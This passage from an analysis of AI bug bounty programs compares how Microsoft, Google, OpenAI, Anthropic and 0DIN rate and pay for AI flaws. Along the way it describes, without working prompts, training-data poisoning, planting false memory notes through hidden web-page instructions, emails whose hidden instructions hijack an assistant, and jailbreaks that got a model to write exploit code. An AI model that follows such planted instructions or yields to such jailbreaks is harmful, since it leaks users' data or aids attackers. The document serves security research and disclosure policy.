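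There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Some website owners use Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages, to frustrate AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one such page ended up in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. One page is far fewer than 250, but it was included without anybody targeting that dataset.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the model. This only helps a developer who knows what to look for. Hu and colleagues got their best results with poison written as ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software update, which a filter for gibberish or fake conversations would miss.

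### Lasting changes without retraining

An attacker may be able to cause a lasting effect without tampering with training. Many assistants store notes about their users and use them in later conversations. Someone who plants a false note can influence the assistant for weeks without changing the model's weights.

Google's 2025 program covers tampering with an assistant's memory as context manipulation. For the victim, the result can look much like training data poisoning. If a hidden instruction in a web page makes an assistant save to memory that its user prefers a certain insurance company, the user may get slanted advice long after closing the page.

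Context manipulation is much easier to investigate than poisoning. A researcher can create two accounts, attack one from the other, and check the result in a new conversation the same day. The test puts nobody else at risk, and comparing the assistant's answers before and after the attack provides evidence that is very hard to get for a poisoned model. The vendor can delete the false note and block the route it came through without retraining the model.

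Context manipulation usually does less damage than poisoning a model, since each attack changes one person's assistant while a poisoned model can reach every user. Google's rewards partly reflect this. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives a maximum of $5,000 for context manipulation, before any bonuses, compared with $20,000 for rogue actions.

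Microsoft's AI table has no equivalent category, so a triager would have to treat the planted note as a prompt injection. The slanted insurance advice would probably get no severity rating, however long it lasted.

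## Jailbreaks and harmful content

A jailbreak usually changes only what the attacker sees, while a poisoned model or a false memory can mislead other people. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude jailbreaks from their general bounties, but OpenAI and Anthropic also run private programs that pay for the most serious ones. OpenAI's top reward for a jailbreak reached $50,000 in July 2026.

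### What the general programs do with them

Microsoft lists eleven categories of content-related issue in its June 2026 classification.

| Category | Content it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) | Help with harmful uses that isn't readily available to the public |
| Malicious uses | Material that greatly reduces the effort or skill needed for harmful or illegal activity |
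| Information integrity | False or misleading material meant to deceive the public |
| Election integrity | False material about elections, meant to mislead |
| Sexual content | Sexual violence, exploitation or graphic material |
| Hate speech | Hatred or discrimination against protected groups |
| Self-harm | Encouragement of suicide or self-injury |
| Inciting violence | Threats, or praise and encouragement of violence |
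| Inappropriate language | Profanity, slurs and abuse |
| Fairness | Unequal treatment or worse service for a demographic group |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Material that depicts or promotes it |

Microsoft's triagers decide only whether a report is in scope for investigation, based on how detailed the model's response was, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. Microsoft gives these issues no severity rating and pays no Copilot bounty for them. Its security response center doesn't accept reports of child abuse material and directs people to the product's reporting feature or a separate form. Microsoft doesn't explain this exception, but a researcher proving such a flaw would have to produce and send material that is illegal in many countries.

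Without ratings, a chatbot that swears and a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent can both be listed as "in scope". The definitions exclude some cases. Help with weapons counts only if it goes beyond what the public can readily find. False election material counts only if it was intended to mislead, so a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date by mistake seems to fall outside the category, even though a voter could miss the election as a result.

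Google asks people who find jailbreaks to report them through the feedback feature in each of its AI products, with details such as the model and the context. SecurityWeek quotes Google's explanation: "We don't believe a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format" for such issues.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, and gives as examples those that produce rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. It excludes general bypasses of OpenAI's content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which implies that a bypass with a serious impact might qualify. But OpenAI would still require specific steps to fix the flaw, which a jailbreak seldom has. OpenAI instead directs researchers to private campaigns on particular harms.

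Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers from its public bounty. It accepts reports of these by email from anyone who can describe the problem in enough detail for staff to reproduce it, but doesn't promise payment.

### Why the vendors don't pay

In its detailed rules, OpenAI calls disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes" (quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*). After a vendor blocks one jailbreak, a slightly different version may still work.

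A case from June 2026 suggests that this reason is partly right. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities and safeguards against their misuse. Researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

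The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by then the company had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. So a vendor can fix a particular jailbreak in less than three weeks if it has to. But *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A company could accept more false alarms to fix one jailbreak that had taken its best product off the market, but doing the same for every report would make the model much less useful to honest users. Anthropic also considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

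Another reason for keeping jailbreaks out of a bounty is that content teams need to see trends across many reports. A single offensive answer may be a fluke, but a thousand complaints about the same subject show where the training is weak. A bounty is badly suited to collecting those complaints because it normally pays the first person to report a flaw and turns away the rest. This is a good reason to use a feedback button for insults and biased answers, but not for a jailbreak that produces working instructions for a weapon, since one report is enough to show the danger.

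The supply of jailbreaks also seems endless. Mozilla's bounty program, 0DIN, already had eleven when the Fable 5 report became news, according to its *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*. 0DIN tests each new model against every jailbreak that has worked before and counts how many still work. It says that defenses keep improving but never stop jailbreaks completely.

Ordinary jailbreaks are plentiful, which is a reason to pay little for them but not necessarily to pay nothing. A vendor could set a low fixed reward and pay only for the first report. The difficulty of checking reports is a bigger obstacle. A triager can see at once whether an attack leaked an email, but may need a biologist to tell whether an answer about a virus is correct. Chatbots can give wrong answers that sound confident, and a researcher who wants a reward has no reason to point out the errors.

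### The case for paying

Critics of the exclusions argue that a dangerous answer can harm third parties even if only the attacker sees it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* asks every lab to pay at least for examples of a model giving substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It points out that people already look for jailbreaks for fun and post them on Twitter. A reward would give them a reason to go to the vendor first.

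The argument is strong only for the few jailbreaks whose answers give the attacker something they couldn't easily get otherwise. Even the jailbreak that shut down Fable 5 may not have done so. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can repeat the comparison with models on the market.

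Vendors largely accept that it matters whether harmful information is already public. Microsoft asks whether weapons information is publicly available, and OpenAI excludes answers that a search engine would supply. They disagree with critics about whether a public bounty is a sensible way to find the dangerous cases. A public offer would invite thousands of strangers to try to extract weapons instructions, and the vendor might need weeks to block what they found.

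*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that newcomers could prove themselves in a test environment that holds nothing sensitive enough to require a confidentiality agreement, and that language models could grade submissions to save staff time. It also suggests rewarding cases in which a model tries to help with an obviously harmful request but gets the facts wrong, so that the vendor doesn't have to check the science. The vendor would then be paying for reports of incorrect answers, but it might reasonably want to know that its model was willing to help. The post acknowledges that such programs may make a "negligible difference" and asks the labs to study their own.

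An outsider who finds a serious jailbreak today has fewer options than one who finds a leak of private emails. They can email Anthropic with no promise of a reward, or apply to a private program and wait. The critics' case is strongest here, because someone no vendor had thought to invite might make the most dangerous discovery.

### How the private bounties work

In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. This was not quite right, because Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. That month it announced a larger offer, for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it hadn't yet released. OpenAI later adopted much the same design. Its biology bounty of 2026 works like this:

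1. A researcher applies with their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI also invites people from a vetted list.
2. Those it accepts sign a confidentiality agreement. For the GPT-5.5 round, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.
3. They join a private platform and try to defeat a fixed challenge. In the GPT-5.5 round, this was a set of five questions about biological safety.
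4. To win, they need one prompt that gets the model to answer every question. Each attempt has to start from a clean chat, with no earlier messages, and must not set off OpenAI's moderation.
5. OpenAI pays the full reward for a universal jailbreak and may pay less for a partial success.

A fixed set of questions makes jailbreaks much easier to rate. The vendor decides in advance which answers it considers dangerous, so nobody has to argue about whether a particular reply was harmful. Its experts can also prepare reference answers and grade every submission against them.

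Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defines a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. In the first round, the model had to answer all ten questions in detail.

| Round | What researchers attacked | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | An unreleased safety system | Ten forbidden questions | $15,000 |
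| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CBRN questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Five questions on biology | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Its safety classifiers | A fixed set of biology questions | $35,000 (reported) |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | A fixed biology challenge | $50,000 |

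The $35,000 figure comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, not from Anthropic. According to the post, the program requires relevant experience and a confidentiality agreement.

Bounty rounds used to be short. Anthropic (2025) ran its May round only until May 18 and moved the participants to a new program, for Claude Opus 4, four days later. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing program on July 9, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward. Keeping the program open is sensible, because a bounty that closes after a few weeks can't test changes the company may make to a safeguard the following month.

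Anthropic's 2024 offer covered cybersecurity as well as weapons, while later rounds focused on weapons and then on biology. Anthropic returned to cybersecurity after the Fable 5 suspension, opening a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities. In its announcements, Anthropic invites researchers to submit these jailbreaks for review but doesn't mention a reward.

Even $50,000 is well below the $172,000 that, as Pogorelec reports, OpenAI offers for exceptional security findings. A researcher who joins a jailbreak bounty also takes a bigger risk. In the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI promised $25,000 only to the first person with a true universal jailbreak, so someone who found another a day later had no guaranteed payment. The confidentiality agreement also prevented that person from publishing the work to build a reputation.

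### How hard "universal" is

More questions make the challenge much harder. If a jailbreak gets a good answer to each question with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it gets good answers to all *n* questions in a single pass is *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per question | All five questions | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's move from ten questions to five would have made the challenge much easier if the questions had stayed equally hard. But a jailbreak that works on one question about a virus will probably work on the next, so asking fewer questions makes less of a difference. OpenAI may also have chosen harder questions.

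Requiring a single jailbreak to work on every question makes practical sense because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person who gets help with only one of them is likely to get stuck on another. The weakness is that some attackers need help with only one step. A trained microbiologist who is missing a single piece of information gains as much from a narrow jailbreak that supplies it as from a universal one.

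An attacker also probably wouldn't care whether one prompt answered every question, since using a different jailbreak for each question yields the same answers. OpenAI recognized this in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) dropped that prize and said only that smaller awards "may be granted" for partial wins. A universal jailbreak is worse for the vendor because people can share it and reuse it on new questions, so paying more for one makes sense. But a team that gets every answer by a slower route has still shown that the safeguard failed.

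### What the rounds found

The safeguard in Anthropic's first round was a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes rules about permitted and forbidden content (help with college chemistry homework is permitted, for example) and uses them to generate artificial training examples for the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the prototype and that none found a universal jailbreak.

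Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight levels in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, or almost 900 per person. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that HackerOne calls borderline-universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. The classifiers therefore failed once if only a strictly universal jailbreak counts, but four times if any method of passing all eight levels counts.

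These results weaken the claim that the supply of jailbreaks is endless. Jailbreaks that produce some forbidden text are very common, but hundreds of motivated people found only one or two universal jailbreaks of a well-guarded system. A vendor can afford to pay generously for universal jailbreaks when they are this rare. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but says only that they "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks.

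In the private rounds, a company pays people to attack a safeguard and learns something useful even if nobody wins, whereas an ordinary bounty pays for a flaw the company can repair. A company can therefore refuse to pay for a jailbreak in one program and offer $50,000 for a jailbreak in another without contradicting itself. This arrangement also means that outsiders learn less. Anthropic has published figures on participation and successes, but OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covers all findings, so the public hears about a winning jailbreak only if OpenAI announces it.

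### A severity scale for jailbreaks

None of the large vendors' bounty tables grades one jailbreak above another. The CVSS formula doesn't help much because it scores most jailbreaks at zero. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It has published an early draft for those that unlock hacking abilities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) singled out the proposal as the part of Anthropic's announcement that security practitioners should watch.

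The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A triager scores a jailbreak on four properties:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches or greatly speeds up the work of an expert.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks it helps with. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
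- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the triager adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. Staff can raise that level, for example if they have no way to block the jailbreak soon, but they can't lower it.

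Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. The two ratings differ because the attacker can now get the same help elsewhere, which is also the distinction behind the strongest version of the critics' argument.

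Scoring discoverability would be a problem if a vendor used the scale to set rewards. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero. This is a reasonable guide to how urgently the vendor should act, but it would give a researcher who spent months on a jailbreak and told only the vendor a lower rating than one who posted an easy trick online. Red Hat's rule for ordinary flaws avoids the problem because its ratings don't change when someone publishes an exploit. Anthropic proposes the scale for deciding how to respond and hasn't tied the levels to payments. It says it would begin deploying defenses immediately against the most severe class.

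### 0DIN, a buyer of other companies' jailbreaks

Mozilla's 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) listed 41 models and products from 14 developers in June 2026, including 12 from OpenAI and 9 from Anthropic. Anyone who meets its age, sanctions and conflict-of-interest rules can submit a finding without an invitation.

0DIN's terms of October 2026 cap rewards at $500 for a Low finding, $2,500 for Medium, $5,000 for High and $15,000 for Severe. The table compares the starting severities in those terms with the prices in 0DIN's *Program Scope* as of June 2026.

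| Kind of flaw | Severity (October 2026) | Listed price (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | Low | $100 |
| Guardrail jailbreak (produces restricted content) | Low to High | $500 to $1,000 |
| Interpreter jailbreak (escapes the restricted environment where a model runs code) | Medium | $2,500 |
| Content manipulation | High | $5,000 |
| Disclosure of weights and layers | Severe | $15,000 |

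A jailbreak can be rated High, which would allow up to $5,000, but the listed price is at most $1,000, so researchers should probably expect the lower figure. Content manipulation earns more. 0DIN's *Security Boundaries* classifies poisoned training data, which Microsoft's AI table no longer covers, as content manipulation.

0DIN has also published two scoring systems. It describes its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework as a reproducible way to score the severity of a jailbreak, and its Social Impact Score as a measure of the harm to society.

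0DIN excludes jailbreaks on some subjects, and the exclusions vary by model. It doesn't pay for jailbreaks that get Anthropic's models to discuss illegal drugs, and for Amazon's Nova and X's Grok models it excludes copyright violations too. The entries for OpenAI's and Google's models have no such exclusions. 0DIN might therefore pay for a drug recipe from GPT-5.5 but would not pay for the same recipe from Claude. It doesn't explain the difference, which has little to do with how dangerous the recipe is.

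0DIN recommends that researchers first send a short summary and the names of the affected models. Within three business days, it tells them whether the finding is in scope and roughly how much it might pay, so they can decide whether to share the details. It aims to check a full report within two weeks and to pay within 30 days of signing a contract. The jailbreak must be new and unpublished, and must work on the latest generation of the model.

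0DIN treats duplicates more generously than the vendors do. The first person to report a Low finding gets the full bounty, the second gets 50% and the third 20%, so a $500 jailbreak could cost 0DIN $850 in total. For more serious findings, people who report the same flaw within seven days of the first report split the bounty. These rules reduce the risk that a researcher works for weeks unpaid, and they give 0DIN some idea of how many people can find the same jailbreak.

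After signing a contract with the researcher, 0DIN tries to contact the model's developer with an overview of the flaw, and the developer can ask for the full report. 0DIN publishes the details of a jailbreak only when it judges that the jailbreak no longer materially affects mainstream models. It has no deadline for publishing these details, whereas a developer that responds to a report of an application flaw gets at most 120 days before publication. The open-ended wait protects the public from a jailbreak that nobody can block, but it also lets a slow developer avoid embarrassment indefinitely.

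0DIN's prices are far below what the private bounties pay. A universal jailbreak for biology could earn $50,000 from OpenAI, at least 50 times 0DIN's top listed price for a guardrail jailbreak. Researchers can also enter contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan relaunched one in October 2026, with $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking leading models. But 0DIN will consider a narrow jailbreak from a stranger, and it credits the finder when it publishes the flaw. For someone without the experience to get into OpenAI's program, $500 and a public credit may be the best offer available.

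## How a rating becomes a payment

A private jailbreak bounty has one challenge and one top prize, but the general programs have to set payments for every kind of flaw they accept. The severity rating only partly determines those payments. In November 2026, a Critical prompt injection earned $8,000 under Microsoft's Copilot program and $30,000 under its program for business applications. If the report was incomplete, the researcher got $800 or $3,000, respectively.

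### What Microsoft pays for flaws in Copilot

The Copilot program covers the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, which people use with a personal account. As of November 29, 2026, Microsoft pays the same amounts for both AI categories in its bug bar (inference manipulation and inferential information disclosure). It pays $8,000 for a complete report of a Critical flaw, $4,000 for an Important one and $1,000 for a Moderate one. It pays nothing for Low-severity flaws.

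Cross-site scripting, a common website flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, earns exactly the same. Code injection, in which the attacker gets the service itself to run code, earns up to $30,000. In May 2026, Microsoft had 14 kinds of flaw in four price bands. These were the awards for reports of the highest quality:

| Kind of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
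|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection, unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control, authentication flaws, database and command injection, server-side request forgery (making a server send requests for the attacker) | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Both AI categories, cross-site scripting and four other kinds of web flaw | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

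The top award in an AI category is about what Microsoft pays for an average eligible report. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports, or about $7,900 each, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026).

*Microsoft Ups the Payout for Moderate Severity Flaws in Copilot Bug Bounty* (Jackson, 2025) gives membership inference and property inference as examples of what the award for Moderate flaws covers. Microsoft normally closes Moderate cases without a fix, so it may pay $1,000 to learn about a privacy leak and then leave it open.

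### A tenth for an incomplete report

Until October 2026, Microsoft graded the quality of each report as low, medium or high, using the definitions in its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*. A low-quality report had enough information to reproduce the flaw but no reliable proof of concept. A medium-quality report had a reliable proof of concept with no unnecessary steps. A high-quality report also correctly explained how the attack worked and, as far as possible, what caused the flaw.

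Microsoft (2026) introduced two new grades across its bounty programs, Complete and Not Complete, for reports submitted from 8 a.m. Pacific Time on October 20. For a Critical AI flaw in Copilot, the old grades paid $8,000, $5,000 and $2,000, while the new ones pay $8,000 and $800. A researcher who had a reliable attack but explained it poorly used to get $5,000. The same report now earns $3,000 more if it is graded Complete, or $4,200 less if it is graded Not Complete.

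Completeness can now affect an award more than severity does. An incomplete report of a Critical flaw earns $800, less than the $1,000 for a complete report of a Moderate one. Under its general bounty terms, Microsoft pays nothing for a submission below its minimum standard.

Microsoft had already used the two labels in its bounty for .NET, its programming framework, where a complete report needs a fully functional exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Boosts .NET Bounty Program Rewards to $40,000*. This is a fair test for ordinary software, where an exploit often works every time, but it is harder to apply to a prompt injection that works one time in five. Under the old definitions, a reliable proof of concept had to reproduce the flaw "within a reasonable period of time", so some attacks that don't work every time could still qualify.

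The cause of an AI flaw is also harder to explain. An outsider can show that Copilot followed an instruction hidden in an email, but can't look inside the model to see why. If triagers require a full explanation before they call a report complete, many good reports of AI flaws will earn a tenth of the listed award.

### How the top AI award rose and fell

| Version | Critical | Important | Moderate | Weakest paid report of a Critical flaw |
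|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| November 2024 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| May 2026 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| November 2026 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $800 |

The first row comes from MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*, which covered the launch of the program for Bing. The program then had only three categories, the third of which was model manipulation. All three were for AI flaws and had the same awards.

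MSPoweruser's list of the findings Microsoft wanted in 2023 includes revealing Bing's internal workings and prompts and getting past the chatbot's session limits. Microsoft removed its list of in-scope findings in November 2024, and by May 2026 it excluded every attack that aims to leak a system prompt. Some researchers who qualified for an award under the first version would therefore get nothing today.

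On November 19, 2024, Microsoft doubled every amount in the table. In early 2025, it expanded the program from three kinds of flaw to 14 and began paying up to $5,000 for Moderate ones. Microsoft's announcement, *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, explains the new awards for Moderate flaws but doesn't mention a cut to the AI categories. Microsoft probably hadn't made one yet, since Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* still listed model manipulation among the flaws with the highest rewards.

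The cut most likely came on May 16, 2025. The program's revision history lists "Updated bounty award table" for that day, without a reason, and no later entry before May 2026 mentions a change in the amounts. The cut was easy to miss because Microsoft still advertised awards of up to $30,000. That maximum now applied to code injection and unsafe deserialization, while the top award for an AI flaw had fallen by 73%.

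The $30,000 may have been partly promotional. Microsoft doubled the Copilot awards on the day it added temporary bonuses to other programs for Zero Day Quest, its hacking competition, and those bonuses ended in March 2025. But the revision history doesn't describe the Copilot increase as temporary. In April 2025, after the competition, Microsoft also introduced AI awards of up to $30,000 for its business applications, and it has kept them.

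In early 2026, Microsoft offered $8,000 for Critical AI flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies, the same as for the consumer version. This is evidence against the idea that Microsoft pays less for Copilot because consumers' chats are less sensitive than companies' records.

### The single highest award

If one report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes Copilot run the attacker's code on Microsoft's servers. The flaw earns at most $8,000 as inference manipulation. As code injection, it earned $30,000 in May 2026 if Microsoft rated it Critical and $20,000 if Important. Microsoft would therefore pay the code injection award, even if the researcher had submitted the flaw as inference manipulation.

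The rule gives researchers a reason to show what an injection ultimately does. Even if the attack doesn't run code, showing that it causes an ordinary information leak can increase the award. In May, this would have raised the award for a Critical flaw from $8,000 to $12,000.

The classification could matter even more if the attack needs a click. A one-click theft of customer data earns $4,000 as an Important AI flaw. If a triager accepted it as ordinary information disclosure and rated it Critical under the online services bug bar, the award would be $12,000.

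Payments for extraction show a similar gap. A researcher can earn at most $4,000 for finding that another user's private prompts leak through the model's answers. In May, the maximum was $20,000 if the prompts leaked through improper access control.

Microsoft decides which category fits, so researchers can't earn more just by relabeling a finding. They need evidence of the data that leaked or the code that ran, and the testing rules limit how far they can go to get it. In late 2024, for example, Microsoft allowed researchers to prove they had administrator access to a database, but not to use that access to run commands on the server.

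Paying for the worst demonstrated result is reasonable because customers are harmed by the result, not the technique. But the award then depends on what the injection happens to give access to. If two people find equally good ways to control Copilot, one can earn $8,000 and the other $30,000 because the second also found a badly protected code interpreter.

### The same flaw in other Microsoft products

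Microsoft's program for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform includes Copilot Studio, where companies build their own AI agents. In November 2026, Microsoft paid $30,000 there for a complete report of a Critical flaw in either AI category, $20,000 for an Important one, and nothing for a Moderate one.

In the business program, an AI flaw earns more than code injection, which pays $20,000 if Critical and $15,000 if Important. Copilot's program reverses that order, paying almost four times as much for code injection as for an AI flaw. Both programs use the same AI bug bar, so the difference comes entirely from their award tables.

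The business program also pays bonuses for flaws that cross from one tenant to another, a tenant being one customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud. The bonus is 100% for Critical flaws and 50% for Important ones:

- Critical AI flaw across tenants: $30,000 × 2 = $60,000
- Important AI flaw across tenants: $20,000 × 1.5 = $30,000

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product affected by EchoLeak and SearchLeak, had its own bounty program only from February 17 to March 18, 2026. Microsoft restricted it to participants in Zero Day Quest's live event. The program offered $8,000 for Critical AI flaws, $4,000 for Important ones and nothing for Moderate ones. It offered the same amounts for ordinary information disclosure, so classifying a leak that way instead of as an AI flaw wouldn't have raised the payment.

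Since then, Microsoft seems to have published no bounty amounts for AI flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its *M365 Bounty Program* covers the online versions of Outlook, Exchange, Teams and other office services, but the November 2026 version doesn't list Copilot and has no AI categories. A researcher could argue that a stolen inbox is information disclosure in Outlook, which pays $12,000 or $6,000, though the flaw is in the assistant, not the mail service.

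Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) promises that the company will pay for critical vulnerabilities in its online services even where no bounty program exists. This should cover another zero-click theft like EchoLeak, but the promise doesn't specify an amount. It also doesn't cover a one-click leak rated Important, so the researcher would have to hope for an award under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy.

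### Google's categories, tiers and bonuses

Rewards in Google's older abuse program ranged from $100 to $13,337 in March 2025. The dedicated AI program of October 2025 raised the top base reward to $20,000. The amounts below combine figures from SecurityWeek, Expert Insights, Particle.news and Miliani.

| Category | Base reward, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions (S1) | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
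| Sensitive data exfiltration (S2) | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| Phishing enablement (A1), model theft (A2), context manipulation (A3) | Up to $5,000 |
| Access control bypass (A4) | Less than $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service (A6) | $100 in standard products, the lowest reward in the program |

A higher product tier does not always mean a higher payment for data theft. A leak from the coding agent Jules, a standard product, earns $15,000, the same as a leak from the higher-tier Gemini apps. In standard products, Google also pays the same for a rogue action as for data theft, although it ranks rogue actions higher.

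Google then adjusts the base reward for the quality of the report and the novelty of the finding. Together, these bonuses can raise the maximum from $20,000 to $30,000, a factor of 1.5. If the same factor applies in every category, the maximum is $22,500 for data exfiltration in a flagship product and $7,500 for model theft.

Google pays extra for an excellent report, while Microsoft withholds most of the award for an incomplete one. This difference matters little to a researcher who is confident of writing a good report, but more to a newcomer, who may find a serious flaw without knowing how to document it.

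Like Microsoft, Google pays only the highest reward a report qualifies for. An attack that both steals emails and changes account settings in a flagship product has a base reward of $20,000, not the combined $35,000.

In 2026, Google cut some Chrome rewards by 90%, researchers told SecurityWeek. The reported changes apply to Chrome and Android, not the AI program. They could still affect rewards for some AI flaws, because Google says the Chrome program has had its own categories for problems in AI features since 2025.

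The two companies disagree about model theft, but neither pays a large sum for reports of it compared with what a competitor might pay for a leading model. The Copilot program pays $8,000 for a vulnerability that lets an attacker steal confidential weights. Google pays at most $5,000, or $7,500 with full bonuses.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty paid up to $7,500 when it opened in March 2026. SecurityWeek reports that to earn the maximum, a researcher must describe a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue and recommend clear steps to fix or limit it. OpenAI sets the amount at its discretion and doesn't promise a fixed sum for each kind of flaw.

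These conditions are stricter than those for accepting a report. An injection that hijacks an agent half the time meets OpenAI's 50% threshold, but a triager may not consider it consistently reproducible. The easiest fix to recommend is usually to limit the agent's permissions, such as by making it ask the user before it sends data to an unknown address.

Which of OpenAI's two programs handles a report can affect the payment more than the severity rating does. The security program's top reward of $172,000 is about 23 times the maximum the safety program offered at launch. Few agent attacks would qualify for the top security reward, but OpenAI's teams can move a report between the programs. A researcher who can show that a hijacked agent exploited an ordinary security flaw has good reason to say so at the start.

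Anthropic treats some products as core and others as non-core, but its policy of May 7, 2026 gives no payment amounts for either group. Under the policy, a product in beta or research preview counts as non-core for one month after release. Flaws in GitHub Actions (automated tasks that run on a software project's code) also count as non-core unless the researcher shows that they affect a core product.

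Assuming that core products pay more, the one-month rule means that someone who finds a flaw in a new AI feature in its first week may earn more by waiting until the fifth to report it. Waiting leaves users exposed, and the finder could lose the payment because Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw.

The policy does set one amount, $100, which Anthropic may pay for a report that leads it to warn about a risk in its documentation, or for a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination. Both outcomes are plausible for AI agents, since Anthropic might decide that users are responsible for an agent's permissions and document the danger instead of changing the product, and agents often rely on other companies' tools. Several flaws with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty, so a researcher shouldn't expect a separate payment for each wording of the same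 injection.

### What the hidden email would earn

The table lists the payment for each of the four outcomes in the earlier email example, using Microsoft's awards of November 2026 and Google's of October 2025. These amounts apply if the researcher is the first to report the flaw, the report is complete, the program covers the assistant, and the change is serious enough to meet each company's definition.

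| What the hidden instructions cause | Microsoft, Copilot | Microsoft, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform | Google, flagship product | Google, with full bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An odd reply and nothing else | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A leak of private emails after a click | $4,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| A leak of private emails with no click | $8,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
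| An unauthorized change to the account | $8,000, or $4,000 with a click | $30,000, or $20,000 with a click | $20,000 | $30,000 |

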